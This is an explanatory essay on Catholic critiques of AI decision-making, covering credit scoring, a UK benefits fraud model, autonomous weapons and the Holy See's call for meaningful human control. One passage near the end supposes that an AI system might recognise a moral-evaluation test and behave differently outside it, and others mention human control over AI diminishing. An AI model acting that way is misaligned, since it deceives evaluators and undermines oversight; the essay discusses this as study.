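# Religious critiques of AI decision-making and the demand for meaningful human control

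## What is an algorithmic decision, and who is objecting to it?

An algorithmic decision is a choice about a person or an action that a computer system makes or largely determines. Banks use such systems to assess loan applications, welfare offices to look for fraud, employers to screen job applicants, hospitals to read scans and armed forces to find targets. Some of these systems use a short statistical formula, and others use a large AI model.

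Critics of this practice include religious bodies, most prominently the Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, which has diplomatic standing and speaks at the United Nations. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, a May 2026 letter on artificial intelligence, Pope Leo XIV says that people must not hand certain decisions to machines. When machines help with other decisions, he wants identifiable people to be accountable for the result.

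Religious critics object to delegation, which means letting a system's output settle a matter without a person judging it afresh. Delegation is often hard to detect because many of these systems do not officially decide anything.

### Scores, recommendations and decisions

A score is a number that estimates something about a person, such as the chance that a borrower will repay. A recommendation attaches a course of action to the score, such as refusing a loan or checking a claim. The action usually depends on whether the score crosses a threshold, which somebody has to choose. A decision settles the matter, and the applicant bears the consequences.

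A person may formally make the decision but in practice only approve the system's recommendation. If a loan officer refuses everyone who scores below the cut-off, for example, the score alone may determine the outcome. Perfect agreement does not prove this, since the officer might check every file carefully and find the system right each time. The officer influences the decision only if they would overrule the system when a file called for it, which is difficult to see from outside.

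The EU's highest court faced the problem in a dispute about credit. SCHUFA, a private German company, sells lenders a score that estimates how likely a person is to meet future payments. A lender turned down a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but kept the inputs and their weights secret. It added that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions.

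In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that division of labour. EU data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". The referring German court had found that a low score led a bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". On that finding, the judges held that producing the score was itself a decision. They reasoned that otherwise OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, which would not count as having decided anything, or get one from the bank, because lenders generally do not know how the score was produced. The ruling did not outlaw credit scoring. The law still allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, that legislation authorises with safeguards, or to which the person has explicitly consented.

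In *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), Nathan Genicot welcomed the judgment but noted an awkward consequence. The same score may be a decision at a bank that follows it mechanically and only one factor at a bank that weighs it against other evidence. The agency that computes the score has legal duties before it knows how the bank will use it. This is difficult for regulators, but it seems right that nobody can tell whether software decides without looking at what people do with its output.

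### A benefits office, a hospital and a target list

In a benefits office, software might estimate the probability that each new claim is fraudulent and flag every claim above a threshold. A clerk then opens each flagged file and either confirms the flag, which stops the payment, or rejects it, which lets the payment go through. The probability is a score, the flag is a recommendation, and the clerk makes the decision, unless the clerk confirms every flag without reading the file.

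Britain has a system much like this. People who apply for Universal Credit, a welfare benefit, can ask for an advance to cover their costs before the first payment arrives. The government paid 1.4 million of these advances to new claimants in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion, or about £570 each. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a transparency record from December 2025, describes a machine learning model that estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent. High-risk requests go to an employee, who reviews the available information and decides whether to pay.

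The British design is more careful than the simple version in one respect. The employee is not told the risk score or whether the model produced the referral, and the department mixes in requests from a random control group. Because employees cannot tell a flag from a random check, they are much less able to defer to the model. This also protects the department's statistics. Officials count a flag as correct when the employee refuses payment, so the model would look perfect if staff simply followed its flags. On that measure, officials find the model about three times as effective as random selection.

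The National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* records that MPs had worried about vulnerable claimants. The Department for Work and Pensions later published a fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025). In the assessment, the same comparison showed that the model referred non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, although employees then refused the two groups' requests at similar rates. For some older age groups, the model made more referrals and fewer of them were correct. Officials judged the concerns "minimal" and promised to retrain the model.

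The Department for Work and Pensions told a parliamentary committee that employees had refused about 7,000 requests flagged by its model over three years, which saved less than £5 million. But the transparency record omits the scale of the model's use, which the department withholds under freedom of information law, so readers cannot work out from it what share of flags employees reject. That share would be the obvious starting point for judging whether the model recommends or decides.

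Official descriptions can also depend on precise wording. In October 2026, the department told an MP that it does not use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). This answer is consistent with the advances model if a request for an advance is not a claim and a check before payment is not an investigation, though these distinctions may not matter much to someone waiting for the money.

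In a hospital, software reads a scan and suggests a diagnosis, which a doctor accepts or overrules. The doctor often has hours or days, can order another test, and can change a treatment that is not working, though the harm from a needless operation or a missed tumour may be permanent. In a war, software might compile a list of possible targets from which an officer approves strikes, and the officer may have minutes to consider each name. The people on the list cannot argue their case, and no one can reverse a killing.

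Benefits decisions seem easier to reverse. In the British system, a claimant who is refused an advance can appeal or ask again, and the refusal does not automatically end the wider claim. But if a family goes without money for three weeks, a successful appeal does not undo that hardship.

### In, on and out of the loop

People who design and regulate these systems describe the human role by its position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in data, computes and acts. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With the human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can stop it, so any remedy comes afterwards. Usage varies. *Good decision making*, an article in the British barristers' magazine Counsel, applies "human-in-the-loop" to any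 automated process with some human input.

The benefits office could take any of these forms. A clerk who must confirm each flag is in the loop. A supervisor who monitors the software as it stops payments automatically, and who can halt it, is on the loop. If payments stop without any such supervision and claimants have to appeal, nobody is in or on the loop. The same terms apply to weapons. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human action, and its operator is on the loop only if there is still time to call off the attack.

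One system can also combine positions, with a human in the loop for some outcomes but not others. The Department for Work and Pensions states that a human makes every payment decision on advances, yet it measures the delay caused by its checks against requests "that are approved automatically". Apparently the software can approve a request on its own, but only a person can refuse one. That may well be sensible, since a wrongful refusal hurts a claimant in a way that a quick payment does not.

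A person's position in or on the loop also doesn't determine how much influence they have. A clerk who clears three hundred flags an hour is in the loop, but may have less influence over what happens than a supervisor on the loop with good information and a working stop button. Many critics therefore ask for meaningful human control, in which people can understand, influence and answer for what a system does rather than just formally approve it.

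### Who speaks for the Catholic Church

Catholic statements on AI vary in authority. *Magnifica Humanitas*, the encyclical on AI, is a papal letter of high teaching authority. A doctrinal note ranks lower. Vatican departments write it, and much of its standing comes from the pope's approval. The departments for doctrine and for culture and education jointly issued one such note, *Antiqua et Nova*, in January 2025. Pope Francis, Leo's predecessor, approved it and ordered its publication. The departments wrote it mainly for those who pass on the faith, such as parents, teachers, pastors and bishops, but hoped for a wider audience.

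A papal address, such as Francis's speech at a G7 session on AI in June 2024, is given to one audience on one occasion. It carries less weight than an encyclical, though later documents often quote it. When the Holy See's representatives speak at the United Nations, they present a position to governments and do not define doctrine, but they can address questions of regulation that a doctrinal text leaves out. In *Antiqua et nova*, a May 2025 commentary on the Vatican note, the Viennese social ethicist Alexander Filipović praised the note's account of the human person but regretted that it did not discuss the global regulation of AI, even in the pages on warfare. Material from one rank of document also appears in another. Leo XIV, for example, cites a recent observation by the Holy See that autonomous weapons make war more "feasible".

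None of this binds people outside the Church, so Leo has to persuade them by argument. He addresses everyone "of goodwill" as well as Catholics. He describes the Church's social teaching as a process of shared discernment, not a handbook of norms, and repeats Francis's view that on many specific questions the Church does not offer "a definitive opinion".

Those arguments rely on a few terms. Human dignity is the equal worth of every person. Leo XIV distinguishes the worth people have by existing, which nothing can diminish, from the respect and living conditions that a society can give them or take away. A wrongful accusation of fraud damages the latter. Christians base dignity on the statement in Genesis that God created human beings in his image. Because dignity is a gift on this view, it does not depend on ability, wealth or good conduct, so a claimant who committed fraud has as much of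 it as the clerk.

The Second Vatican Council, the assembly of bishops that met in the 1960s, defined the common good as the set of social conditions that allow people, singly or in groups, to reach their fulfilment more fully and easily. Leo insists that it is more than a sum of individual benefits, which implies that saving money across a welfare system would not be enough to show that a fraud model serves the common good. Subsidiarity is the principle that decisions belong with the smallest community able to make them well. Earlier popes used it chiefly to restrain the state. Leo applies it to large technology companies, which he says are now the highest level of power in digital life because they hold the data and expertise and set the conditions of access.

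### The claim and the objections to it

The strong form of the claim is that people may never delegate certain decisions to a machine, however consistent its judgments. Leo XIV includes lethal and "otherwise irreversible" decisions among these. The earlier Vatican note also reserves decisions about patients' treatment to human beings. Many treatment decisions are reversible, so the two documents differ slightly on which decisions people must make themselves.

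The weaker claim concerns decisions about matters such as jobs, credit and public services. Software may assist with these decisions if people remain in control and someone can justify the outcome, correct it and remedy any harm. The target list clearly falls under the strong claim, and the benefits office falls mostly under the weaker one. The hospital is harder to place because software may help with the diagnosis, but a person must choose the treatment.

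Critics of the demand for human control make three objections. The first is that the demand may be too vague. "Control" could mean a signature or a complete re-examination of the file, and anyone who drafts a law or a treaty has to know which. The second is that it may require something people cannot do. People tend to accept a machine's output even when other evidence should raise doubt, which psychologists call automation bias, and a clerk with hundreds of flags to clear may not be supervising the software in any real sense. The third, perhaps the hardest to answer, is that machines sometimes decide better than people. If the benefits software alone would turn away fewer honest claimants than the clerks do, insisting on clerks means that more honest people go without their money, and defenders of human control owe those people an explanation.

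## What has the Holy See asked for?

The Holy See first demanded human control in arms talks, years before any pope wrote at length about AI. Its diplomats raised the matter in Geneva in 2013 with the states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. They have raised it many times since, variously describing the human role as "involvement", "control", "supervision" and "oversight". The popes later took up the demand and added a separate one about civil decisions.

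### The first statements in Geneva

Archbishop Silvano Tomasi, then the Holy See's representative to the UN in Geneva, spoke there on 14 November 2013. Most of his speech concerned armed drones, which people fly remotely, but he opened with autonomous weapons. His chief worry was that pre-programmed systems cannot make moral judgments about life and death.

This was probably the Holy See's first public statement on autonomous weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *More states speak out at UN* lists 30 states that addressed the subject between 30 May and 31 October 2013, and the Holy See is not among them. The first statement may have come later, though. Tomasi's disarmament attaché, Antoine Abi Ghanem, wrote in *Remarks on the Holy See's Statement on Weaponized Drones* that the speech dealt "exclusively" with drones, because autonomous weapons would have their own meeting in 2014.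 The Holy See (2014) described the speech the same way.

In the same speech, Tomasi argued that even a drone with a human in the loop could end up without "the essential human component". To prevent this, he said, the people who decide should be trained and well informed, and should have "reasonable and sufficient time". An officer with a minute for each name on a target list would probably not have enough time by this standard, however well trained. Few later Holy See statements are as concrete about what a human decision-maker needs.

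The first speech wholly about autonomous weapons followed on 13 May 2014, and Vatican Radio's *Archbishop Tomasi* (2014) gives the text. Tomasi asked whether well-programmed machines could replace humans in decisions over life and death, and answered no. He called for "meaningful human involvement" and "meaningful human intervention" in such decisions. He allowed that engineers might one day build a weapon that complied with the law of war in a technical sense, but said this would not be enough.

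The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Country Views on Killer Robots* (2017) dates the Holy See's call for a ban to the same day. Ecuador and Egypt also called for one that day, and only Pakistan had done so earlier. Yet Tomasi's prepared text does not explicitly request a ban. He urged states to act before the technology spread, as they had with blinding lasers.

In an April 2015 address, which Vatican Radio (2015) published in full, he said explicitly that it would be wise to prohibit weapons that can kill and "at the same time escape effective human control". He wanted to prohibit the combination of lethal capacity with a possible loss of control, and added that autonomy as such was not the main concern.

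On that wording, a highly autonomous weapon might be acceptable if its commander could effectively control it. But Tomasi required that anyone who used an armed robot have an assurance that it would never do anything its user had forbidden, and he thought nobody could give that assurance absolutely. He cited bugs, hacking and logical limits that theorists had found in algorithms. Taken literally, his condition would rule out nearly every armed robot, so the ban may have been broader in practice than its wording suggests.

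### The Rome Call and three adjectives

The Vatican addressed civil uses of AI separately. In February 2020 the Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body that works mainly on bioethics, signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics with Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the Italian government. Leaders of other faiths signed later. The signatories endorsed six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy.

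The Rome Call's six principles do not include human control. The signatories did want people to be able to learn the logic behind an algorithm's decisions, which is closer to what OQ wanted from SCHUFA than to what Tomasi wanted from armies. The Rome Call is a voluntary pledge, so a company that signs it takes on no legal duty.

In Geneva, meanwhile, the vocabulary kept shifting. In August 2021 the Holy See's delegation called for "meaningful human control over weapon systems", as the National Catholic Register reported. That December, at a review conference of the weapons treaty, the Vatican diplomat John Putzer asked instead for "adequate, meaningful, and consistent human supervision". According to Zengarini (2021), in *Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots*, he explained each adjective:

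- Only adequate supervision can preserve ethical principles and ensure that armies comply with humanitarian law.
- Meaningful supervision implies that the human person guides the research, development and use of weapons, even where no specific rule applies. Putzer connected this with the Martens Clause, a provision in the laws of war that offers people some protection in cases no treaty covers.
- Consistent supervision means that a weapon can at no time contradict what the human authority set as the main purpose or result of its intervention.

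Engineers could try to test the last of these. But a weapon that reliably pursued its assigned purpose would pass even if nobody was watching it, so the test would show more about whether the weapon follows instructions than about whether anyone supervises it. Putzer's account of "meaningful" is looser still. He described an outlook that should govern the whole process of making weapons, whereas many lawyers and engineers use the word for what a particular person can know and do at the moment of attack. When the Holy See uses "meaningful" in a statement, it is therefore not necessarily asking for what they would understand by the word.

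Putzer also repeated the Holy See's request for a moratorium on these weapons while states negotiated, and proposed an international organisation that would help all states share in the peaceful uses of AI.

In September 2023 the Holy See's foreign minister, Archbishop Paul Gallagher, used the same adjectives at the UN General Assembly but replaced "supervision" with "oversight". The Star's *Vatican presses world leaders at UN to work on rules* (2023) reports that he asked for a pause on lethal autonomous weapons until an agreement could be negotiated. His phrase also appears in the Holy See's *Statement at the opening of Working Group II on Emerging Technologies*, next to a warning about weapons that lack "appropriate human control".

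In May 2025 the Holy See told a UN meeting that decisions over life and death must remain under "meaningful human control", and it supported a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons by 2026. In October 2025 it objected to weapons that operate without "meaningful human control and oversight". In February 2026, Crux (2026) reported, its representative spoke of "human control and judgement in the use of force" and again called for a moratorium. The Holy See's speakers did not explain whether "oversight" or "judgement" was meant to add anything to "control".

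### From Francis to the doctrinal note

At the G7 in June 2024, Pope Francis asked leaders in person to reconsider the development of lethal autonomous weapons and ultimately ban their use, starting with a commitment to "ever greater and proper human control". He added that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. That last demand is absolute, while "ever greater" control is a matter of degree, but the two are compatible if states first tighten control and then prohibit any weapons still outside it. Francis seems to have had that order in mind. Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, by then the Holy See's representative in Geneva, opened his August *Statement to the Second Session of the 2024 Group of Governmental Experts* (2024) there by referring to the G7 speech.

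*Antiqua et Nova*, a note issued by Vatican departments in January 2025, repeats Francis's words on weapons and sets out what is expected of everyone else who uses AI. It starts from the premise that only a human being is a moral agent, someone who decides freely and accepts the consequences. It concludes that ultimate responsibility for a decision made with AI must rest with the human decision-makers, and that someone must be accountable at each stage of the process.

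*Antiqua et Nova* also calls for identifying the goals people have given a system, and warns that control over AI may diminish as models become better at learning independently. This concern is broader than Tomasi's question of whether a soldier could restrain a particular weapon, because it is about whether people can keep a whole technology directed at human purposes.

The departments were more permissive about ordinary uses of AI than their language about moral agency might suggest. They wrote that people who use AI for a task and follow its results are "ultimately responsible for the power they have delegated", which does not forbid delegation. A benefits office whose clerks confirmed every flag without reading the file would have to answer for each refusal, but the departments did not say that it must stop.

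*Antiqua et Nova* urges caution about social scoring, the practice of rating people by their behaviour, characteristics or history. It quotes Francis, who called for caution in delegating judgments to algorithms that process data on a person's past. It categorically rejects letting AI decide to kill, and says that decisions about medical treatment "should never be delegated to AI".

### Decisions that no machine may take

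Leo XIV stated the prohibition in its most general form in paragraph 198 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, where he wrote that it is "not permissible" to entrust "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to artificial systems. He was answering people who speak of "artificial moral agents", machines that might tell right from wrong more consistently than a person can. He did not dispute that possibility, but argued that moral judgment involves conscience and personal responsibility as well as calculation, so better test results would not change his conclusion.

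Leo also tightened the rule for military AI generally. *Antiqua et Nova*, the 2025 note, said that AI in armaments "should be subject to the highest levels of ethical scrutiny". Leo wrote that it "must be subject to the most rigorous ethical constraints". His wording is stricter because a general can still carry out a plan unchanged after it has been scrutinized, which is harder under a constraint.

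Paragraph 199 contains three criteria for judging the use of AI in war. The first is personal responsibility. Leo wants a chain of responsibility that others can identify and verify, running through the people who design, train, authorise and use the technology. The second is the "moral timeframe" for a judgment. AI speeds up decisions, but he says speed and efficiency should never be the supreme motive for irreversible ones in war. The third is identifying and protecting civilians. He thinks technology that lets people attack without seeing a human face makes it easier to start killing, and he says those who select targets must not confuse combatants with non-combatants.

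The second criterion is perhaps the most useful addition, because it applies even when a human is in the loop. If software produces names faster than officers can consider them, an army could slow the software down or add officers. If it instead gave officers less time per name, it would be letting efficiency govern the decision. But Leo sets no minimum time, and neither did Tomasi's phrase "reasonable and sufficient".

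In paragraph 200 Leo derives three requirements, which he calls non-negotiable:

1. Every system used in war must allow people to retrace and reconstruct how a decision came about, so that nobody can shift the blame onto "the machine".
2. Nobody may delegate the decision to use lethal force to "opaque or automated processes". It must remain under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control".
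3. States and others must establish a shared framework, including at the international level, to curb the arms race and protect civilians and the infrastructure they depend on.

The first of these is hard to reconcile with an earlier passage in the encyclical. Leo writes there that developers "cultivate" current AI systems more than they build them, and that the systems' internal computations remain unknown even to science. If that is right, no investigator could reconstruct every step from the data to the recommendation. Perhaps Leo means only the steps that people can record, such as what data went in, what the system recommended, who approved the strike and how long they took. An army could meet that requirement today. A stricter reading would also require an explanation of why the system picked a particular person, which would rule out many AI systems for targeting.

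The word "opaque" in the second requirement raises the same difficulty. Automation and opacity are separate faults, since a simple automated rule can be transparent and an opaque model may only advise. By listing both, Leo seems to rule out an arrangement in which an officer formally decides but relies on a recommendation that nobody can explain. The summary by the American bishops' conference, the USCCB, leaves out opacity. It rules out handing lethal force to "automated processes" and asks for "self-aware, responsible human control". It also omits the word "effective", which Tomasi had used in 2015 to separate control from the appearance of it.

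### Decisions that someone must answer for

Leo treats decisions about jobs, credit, public services and reputation differently. In paragraph 102, he warns that institutions might delegate them "fully" to automated systems, which have no understanding of mercy or of the hope that people can change. He does not say that software may never make these decisions, but in the next two paragraphs he describes it as wrong when an algorithm selects who is worthy "without anyone bearing responsibility for that judgment", or when a system excludes people who then cannot appeal.

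In paragraph 105, he proposes accountability as the remedy. It must be possible to identify who has to account for a decision, justify it and monitor it, and where necessary to challenge the decision and repair the harm. For someone refused an advance on a benefit, this would mean a responsible official or office, a reason for the refusal, a way to contest it and some redress if it was wrong. The British claimants described earlier have part of this, because they can appeal or ask again. Whether they have the rest depends on what they learn about the reasons for the refusal and whether anyone compensates them for the weeks without money.

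A fully automated system might meet these conditions if paragraph 105 is read alone. A bank could let software refuse loans, name a director who answers for the results, explain each refusal and compensate applicants for mistakes. Paragraph 102 makes this harder to accept. If the trouble with software is that it has no mercy, an appeal to another program would not address it, and a person would have to hear the case at some point, though Leo does not say when. The most natural reading is that he would accept automated routine approvals more readily than automated refusals, but he never draws that distinction.

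He also asks for robust laws, independent oversight, informed users and, at times, slower adoption. He says "alignment", the effort to make AI systems act on human values, is not enough if a few companies choose the values without public discussion. He wants communities to be able to make choices and corrections, and objects to limiting them to "mere oversight" of standards others have already set.

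On 21 August 2026, Leo took these ideas to a network of Catholic lawmakers and told them that their task was to guide innovation wisely, not to hinder it. In his *Address to Participants in the Meeting of the International Catholic Legislators Network*, Leo XIV (2026) asked for laws that protect privacy, prevent exploitation and ensure transparency, with independent oversight at local, national and international levels. He did not discuss weapons or say that any decision must be left to humans.

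A week later he received members of an international institute of public administration. *Audience with members of the "Institut International des Sciences Administratives"* (2026) quotes him as calling it a serious problem that "decisions concerning human life are being entrusted to machines". He gave no example, so he could have meant decisions to kill or decisions about how people live. The second, wider meaning seems more likely because his listeners study public administration.

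### What the Holy See accepts

These prohibitions still allow many uses of AI. Leo calls it a valuable tool with tangible benefits in many fields, and says that to "disarm" AI, his term for freeing it from military and commercial rivalry, does not mean rejecting technology. The 2025 note says AI has immense potential in medicine, including help with diagnosis, and could help organisations find people in need. A welfare office that used AI to search its records for families missing out on benefits would fit that description well.

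The Holy See also accepts some military uses of AI and robotics. In 2014 Tomasi spoke of military experts who valued robots for bomb disposal, evacuating the wounded and surveying a battlefield, but he drew the line where machines move from gathering intelligence to "actually engaging human targets". *Antiqua et Nova*, the 2025 note, says that AI's analytical abilities could help nations seek peace and ensure security. A system that compiles a target list is hard to classify under Tomasi's distinction, because it gathers intelligence and also performs much of the target selection.

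Leo also approves of efforts to give AI systems good values, though he thinks even a well-behaved machine is not entitled to decide who dies. Directly after prohibiting machines from making irreversible decisions, he says this does not reduce the importance of instilling values and sound judgment in them "as far as possible". He mentions "allowing AI models to establish appropriate boundaries", which may mean letting a model refuse some requests.

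### How far does "irreversible" reach?

The prohibition in paragraph 198 is under the heading "Weapons and artificial intelligence", and the sentences around it concern war. In the next paragraph, Leo refers to "the irreversible decisions made in the context of war". A reader could reasonably conclude that he was thinking only of war, where a strike may destroy a dam or a hospital as well as kill people.

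The sentence is broader, and so is his reason for it. If moral judgment requires conscience and recognition of the other as a person, that seems as true for a judge sending someone to prison as for an officer approving a strike. A prisoner cannot get back years served after a wrongful conviction. Medicine raises the same question, since no one can undo an amputation, though the 2025 note already answers it for treatment.

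Leo presumably means harm that is grave as well as permanent, but he does not say how grave. Almost every serious decision has some effect that nobody can undo, including three weeks without money. If any such effect were enough to trigger the prohibition, it would also cover decisions about credit and public services, and Leo would have had no reason to write more lenient rules for them.

On 30 October 2026, Leo addressed AI scientists whom the Pontifical Academy for Life had invited to the Vatican, together with the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of advanced technology. He told them that "certain decisions must never be delegated", and named decisions affecting "human life, freedom, and the use of force". The Italian text, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026), cites paragraphs 198–200 of the encyclical at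 this point. By adding freedom, Leo appears to read those paragraphs as covering arrest, detention and perhaps border control. An address has less authority than an encyclical, but this one is good evidence of what Leo meant in the encyclical.

Vatican City's governing commission issued its own guidelines on AI, which took effect in January 2025. They allow AI in judicial work for research and organisation, but leave the interpretation of the law to judges. They also prohibit uses that discriminate against people or manipulate them subliminally, and provide for a five-member commission to monitor the technology.

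### "Control", "oversight" and a list of suspects

The English and Italian versions of Leo's October address differ on an important point. In the English version, quoted in Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*, Leo warned that a person "placed on a target list or entered into a border control database" may be reduced to a data point. The Italian version has "lista di soggetti sospetti", a list of suspects, instead of "target list".

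The English wording, a target list, keeps the example close to the encyclical's paragraphs on war, since an army attacks the people on such a list. The Italian wording, a list of suspects, covers people who may face arrest, extra checks or only a closer look at their papers. That brings in police watchlists and, at a stretch, claimants flagged by a fraud model. The Italian also fits better with the border database in the same sentence. In both versions, Leo describes a danger in such lists but does not say that computers may never compile them.

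The English and Italian versions differ again on what people must do. In English, decisions about life, freedom and force must remain subject to "effective, informed and responsible human oversight". The Italian phrase is "controllo umano efficace, informato e responsabile". "Controllo" can mean control, but it can also mean a check or an inspection, as when Leo mentions border controls in the same speech. The Italian text uses a separate word, "supervisione", for independent bodies that supervise the industry. Five months earlier, translators of the encyclical had used "human control" in the passage on lethal force. The change to "oversight" probably reflects the two meanings of the Italian word rather than a softening of Leo's position. Silverman (2026), in *Pope Leo says AI 'must be disarmed' ahead of weapons talks*, quoted the English sentence with "oversight" and summarised it as a demand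 for "human control".

The choice of word matters to people who write rules. A supervisor who watches an automatic system and can stop it exercises oversight, which might satisfy the English sentence. Supervision alone would not satisfy the words Leo used to introduce that sentence, because if people may never delegate a decision, a person has to make it.

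## Why would it be wrong for a machine to judge a person?

Leo XIV and the Vatican departments suggest three reasons why a machine should not judge a person: it has no conscience, it cannot show mercy, and it reduces the people it judges to data. Leo's reason cannot be that machines make mistakes, because he forbids people to delegate lethal and irreversible decisions even to a machine that judges more consistently than they do. He and the departments did not present their reasons as formal arguments, but numbering the premises makes it easier to see which depend on Christian belief and which might be false.

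### The argument from conscience

For Leo XIV, moral judgment involves conscience, personal responsibility and recognising the other as a person. In paragraph 99 of the encyclical he denies that AI systems have a conscience, because they do not tell good from evil, see what a situation ultimately means or answer for the results. The 2025 Vatican note adds that only a human being is self-aware enough to hear the voice of conscience and follow it. Together these give an argument:

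1. Some decisions about people call for a moral judgment about the particular case.
2. Only a subject who grasps good and evil, and who accepts the consequences of deciding, can make a moral judgment.
3. Machines are not such subjects.
4. Machines can therefore produce outputs that match a moral judgment, but they cannot make one.
5. So if people delegate one of these decisions to a machine, nobody makes the judgment that the case called for.

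The last step explains why accuracy would not change Leo's mind, because a coin that happened to give the right verdict in every trial would still not have judged anyone.

The first premise holds for some decisions and not others. Sharkey (2018), in a survey of arguments about autonomous weapons, describes Red Cross guidelines on when a civilian who joins in fighting becomes a legitimate target. The civilian's actions must cross a threshold of harm, cause that harm directly, and aim to support one side in the conflict. Sharkey doubts that anyone could easily turn such guidelines into unambiguous rules for a computer. This objection is weaker now than it was in 2018, because language models, the programs behind chatbots, can work from ordinary prose. But applying the guidelines still requires a judgment about a particular person. Checking whether a claimant has reached pension age requires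 no such judgment, so the argument gives no reason to keep a human in that check.

A harder problem is that somebody may have made the moral judgment earlier. The officials who set a fraud model's threshold have consciences, and they make a moral decision about how many honest claimants they are willing to inconvenience for each fraud they catch. A defender of the argument can reply that these officials judged a policy and never considered the woman whose payment has just stopped. That matters only if the department owes her an individual judgment, which is an unproven premise of the argument.

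### A version without theology

The 2025 note describes conscience as drawing a person towards God, the "supreme Good", but a secular reader can accept the argument without that belief. Keshet (2026), an engineer at the Technion in Israel, reaches much the same conclusion from the philosophy of mind in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*. He writes about language models, which produce text by repeatedly calculating how likely each possible next word is and selecting one.

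Keshet argues that only an agent who can take on commitments can be morally responsible, and that such an agent must have thoughts that mean something to it. A thermometer that shows the wrong temperature has malfunctioned, but it is not mistaken, because only the people who read it take the number to be about the weather. Keshet thinks the same is true of language models. A model may answer the same question differently on two occasions, but he attributes this to random selection rather than a choice between reasons. He accepts that people can call a model's answers right or wrong and use them to make decisions, but he thinks they should not treat the judgment as the model's own.

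Keshet's critics are likely to be functionalists, who hold that a state is a belief or a desire because of the role it plays, whatever it is made of. They can answer that calling a model a statistical selector doesn't show that it lacks reasons, any more than calling a brain a mass of firing cells shows that people lack them. Keshet needs a further argument that meaning cannot arise from statistical selection. He takes it partly from the philosopher John Searle, who held that following formal rules for symbols is not enough for understanding, a claim philosophers have disputed for more than forty years.

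### Could a machine be a moral agent?

Philosophers had debated "artificial moral agents" long before Leo wrote about them. Luciano Floridi and J.W. Sanders argued in *On the morality of artificial agents* (2004) that artificial agents can be moral agents, and Carissa Véliz argued the opposite in *Moral zombies* (2021).

The claim that it is wrong for a machine to judge a person can mean several different things. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes moral competence, the capacity to notice what matters morally and reach suitable judgments, from moral agency, the capacity to act for moral reasons and bear responsibility. Moral status is a third concept, and it applies to anything that others can harm or wrong.

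Some proposals for artificial moral agents address only competence. *Black Box Deployed* (2025) sets out criteria for deciding whether a language model is fit for morally important work, such as whether its outputs reliably match moral expectations and whether people can correct it. These criteria don't require anyone to show that the model understands anything. Leo could accept them and still object, because he disagrees only with those who think competence is enough to entitle a machine to decide.

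In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) make the bolder claim that a machine without any feelings could have the disposition that distinguishes a sincere citizen from an opportunist, which is to keep to principles of justice even when breaking them would be to their advantage. They start from the political philosopher John Rawls, who thought that persons have a sense of justice, meaning that they can understand principles of justice, apply them, and act from them rather than merely in line with them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar take acting from principles to mean having this disposition, though Rawls's condition, like Leo's, seems to require something inward.

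Howells-Whitaker and Lazar add that people are in no position to demand more. Kant thought that people cannot be certain even that they themselves have acted from duty. A machine's commitment might be easier to check, because researchers could place a system in the majority in one simulated vote and in the minority in another, and see whether its principles changed with its interests. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar acknowledge that a system might recognise such a test and behave differently outside it. They also do not think any current system has what Rawls called a sense of justice.

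This seriously challenges the first half of premise 2, that a moral judge must grasp good and evil. If grasping them means responding to them reliably, a future machine may qualify. Some mechanisms that Howells-Whitaker and Lazar suggest are less convincing. One is a separate program that monitors a system and intercepts any action that breaks the rules, which seems closer to a guard than a conscience. They also cite Kilov and colleagues (2025). Participants in that study rated language models' moral reasoning at or above human level when the morally relevant facts of a case were clear, but below it when they were not, and a benefits file seldom has those facts marked.

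The second half of premise 2, accepting the consequences, is harder for a machine to satisfy. A system could act justly in every test and still have nothing at stake in the outcome, and no court can currently hold it accountable.

### The dispute over paragraph 99

The argument also needs premise 3, which drew the most criticism of Leo. He wrote in paragraph 99 of the encyclical that AI systems do not undergo experiences or feel joy or pain. At the Vatican event that launched the encyclical on 25 May 2026, Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said that his team, which studies what happens inside AI models, keeps finding internal states that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease". He added that he did not know what this meant.

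Joshua Hochschild, a philosopher at Mount St. Mary's University in Maryland, agrees with Leo about this but observes in National Catholic Register's *No, AI Isn’t Conscious. But Saying So Invites Further Discernment* (2026) that the encyclical offers no argument for it. He lists three that Leo could have given:

- The Church teaches that God creates each human soul directly, so human consciousness might have a source that no engineer can supply.
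- Philosophers in the tradition of Aristotle hold that a human being is a single whole of matter and form, and that the mind can grasp universal concepts, which no physical thing fully captures.
- Common sense tells people that cameras do not see and thermostats do not feel, and a complicated program on a chip may be no different.

Hochschild concedes that the appeal to common sense no longer settles much, because many people in the technology industry find it just as natural to think that the right physical patterns would produce a mind. UnHerd's *Pope Leo's encyclical fails to tackle the AI threat* (2026) makes a similar complaint from within Catholic thought, arguing that the tradition has a great deal to say about how the intellect grasps the essence of things, but that Leo touched on it too briefly to affect the debate.

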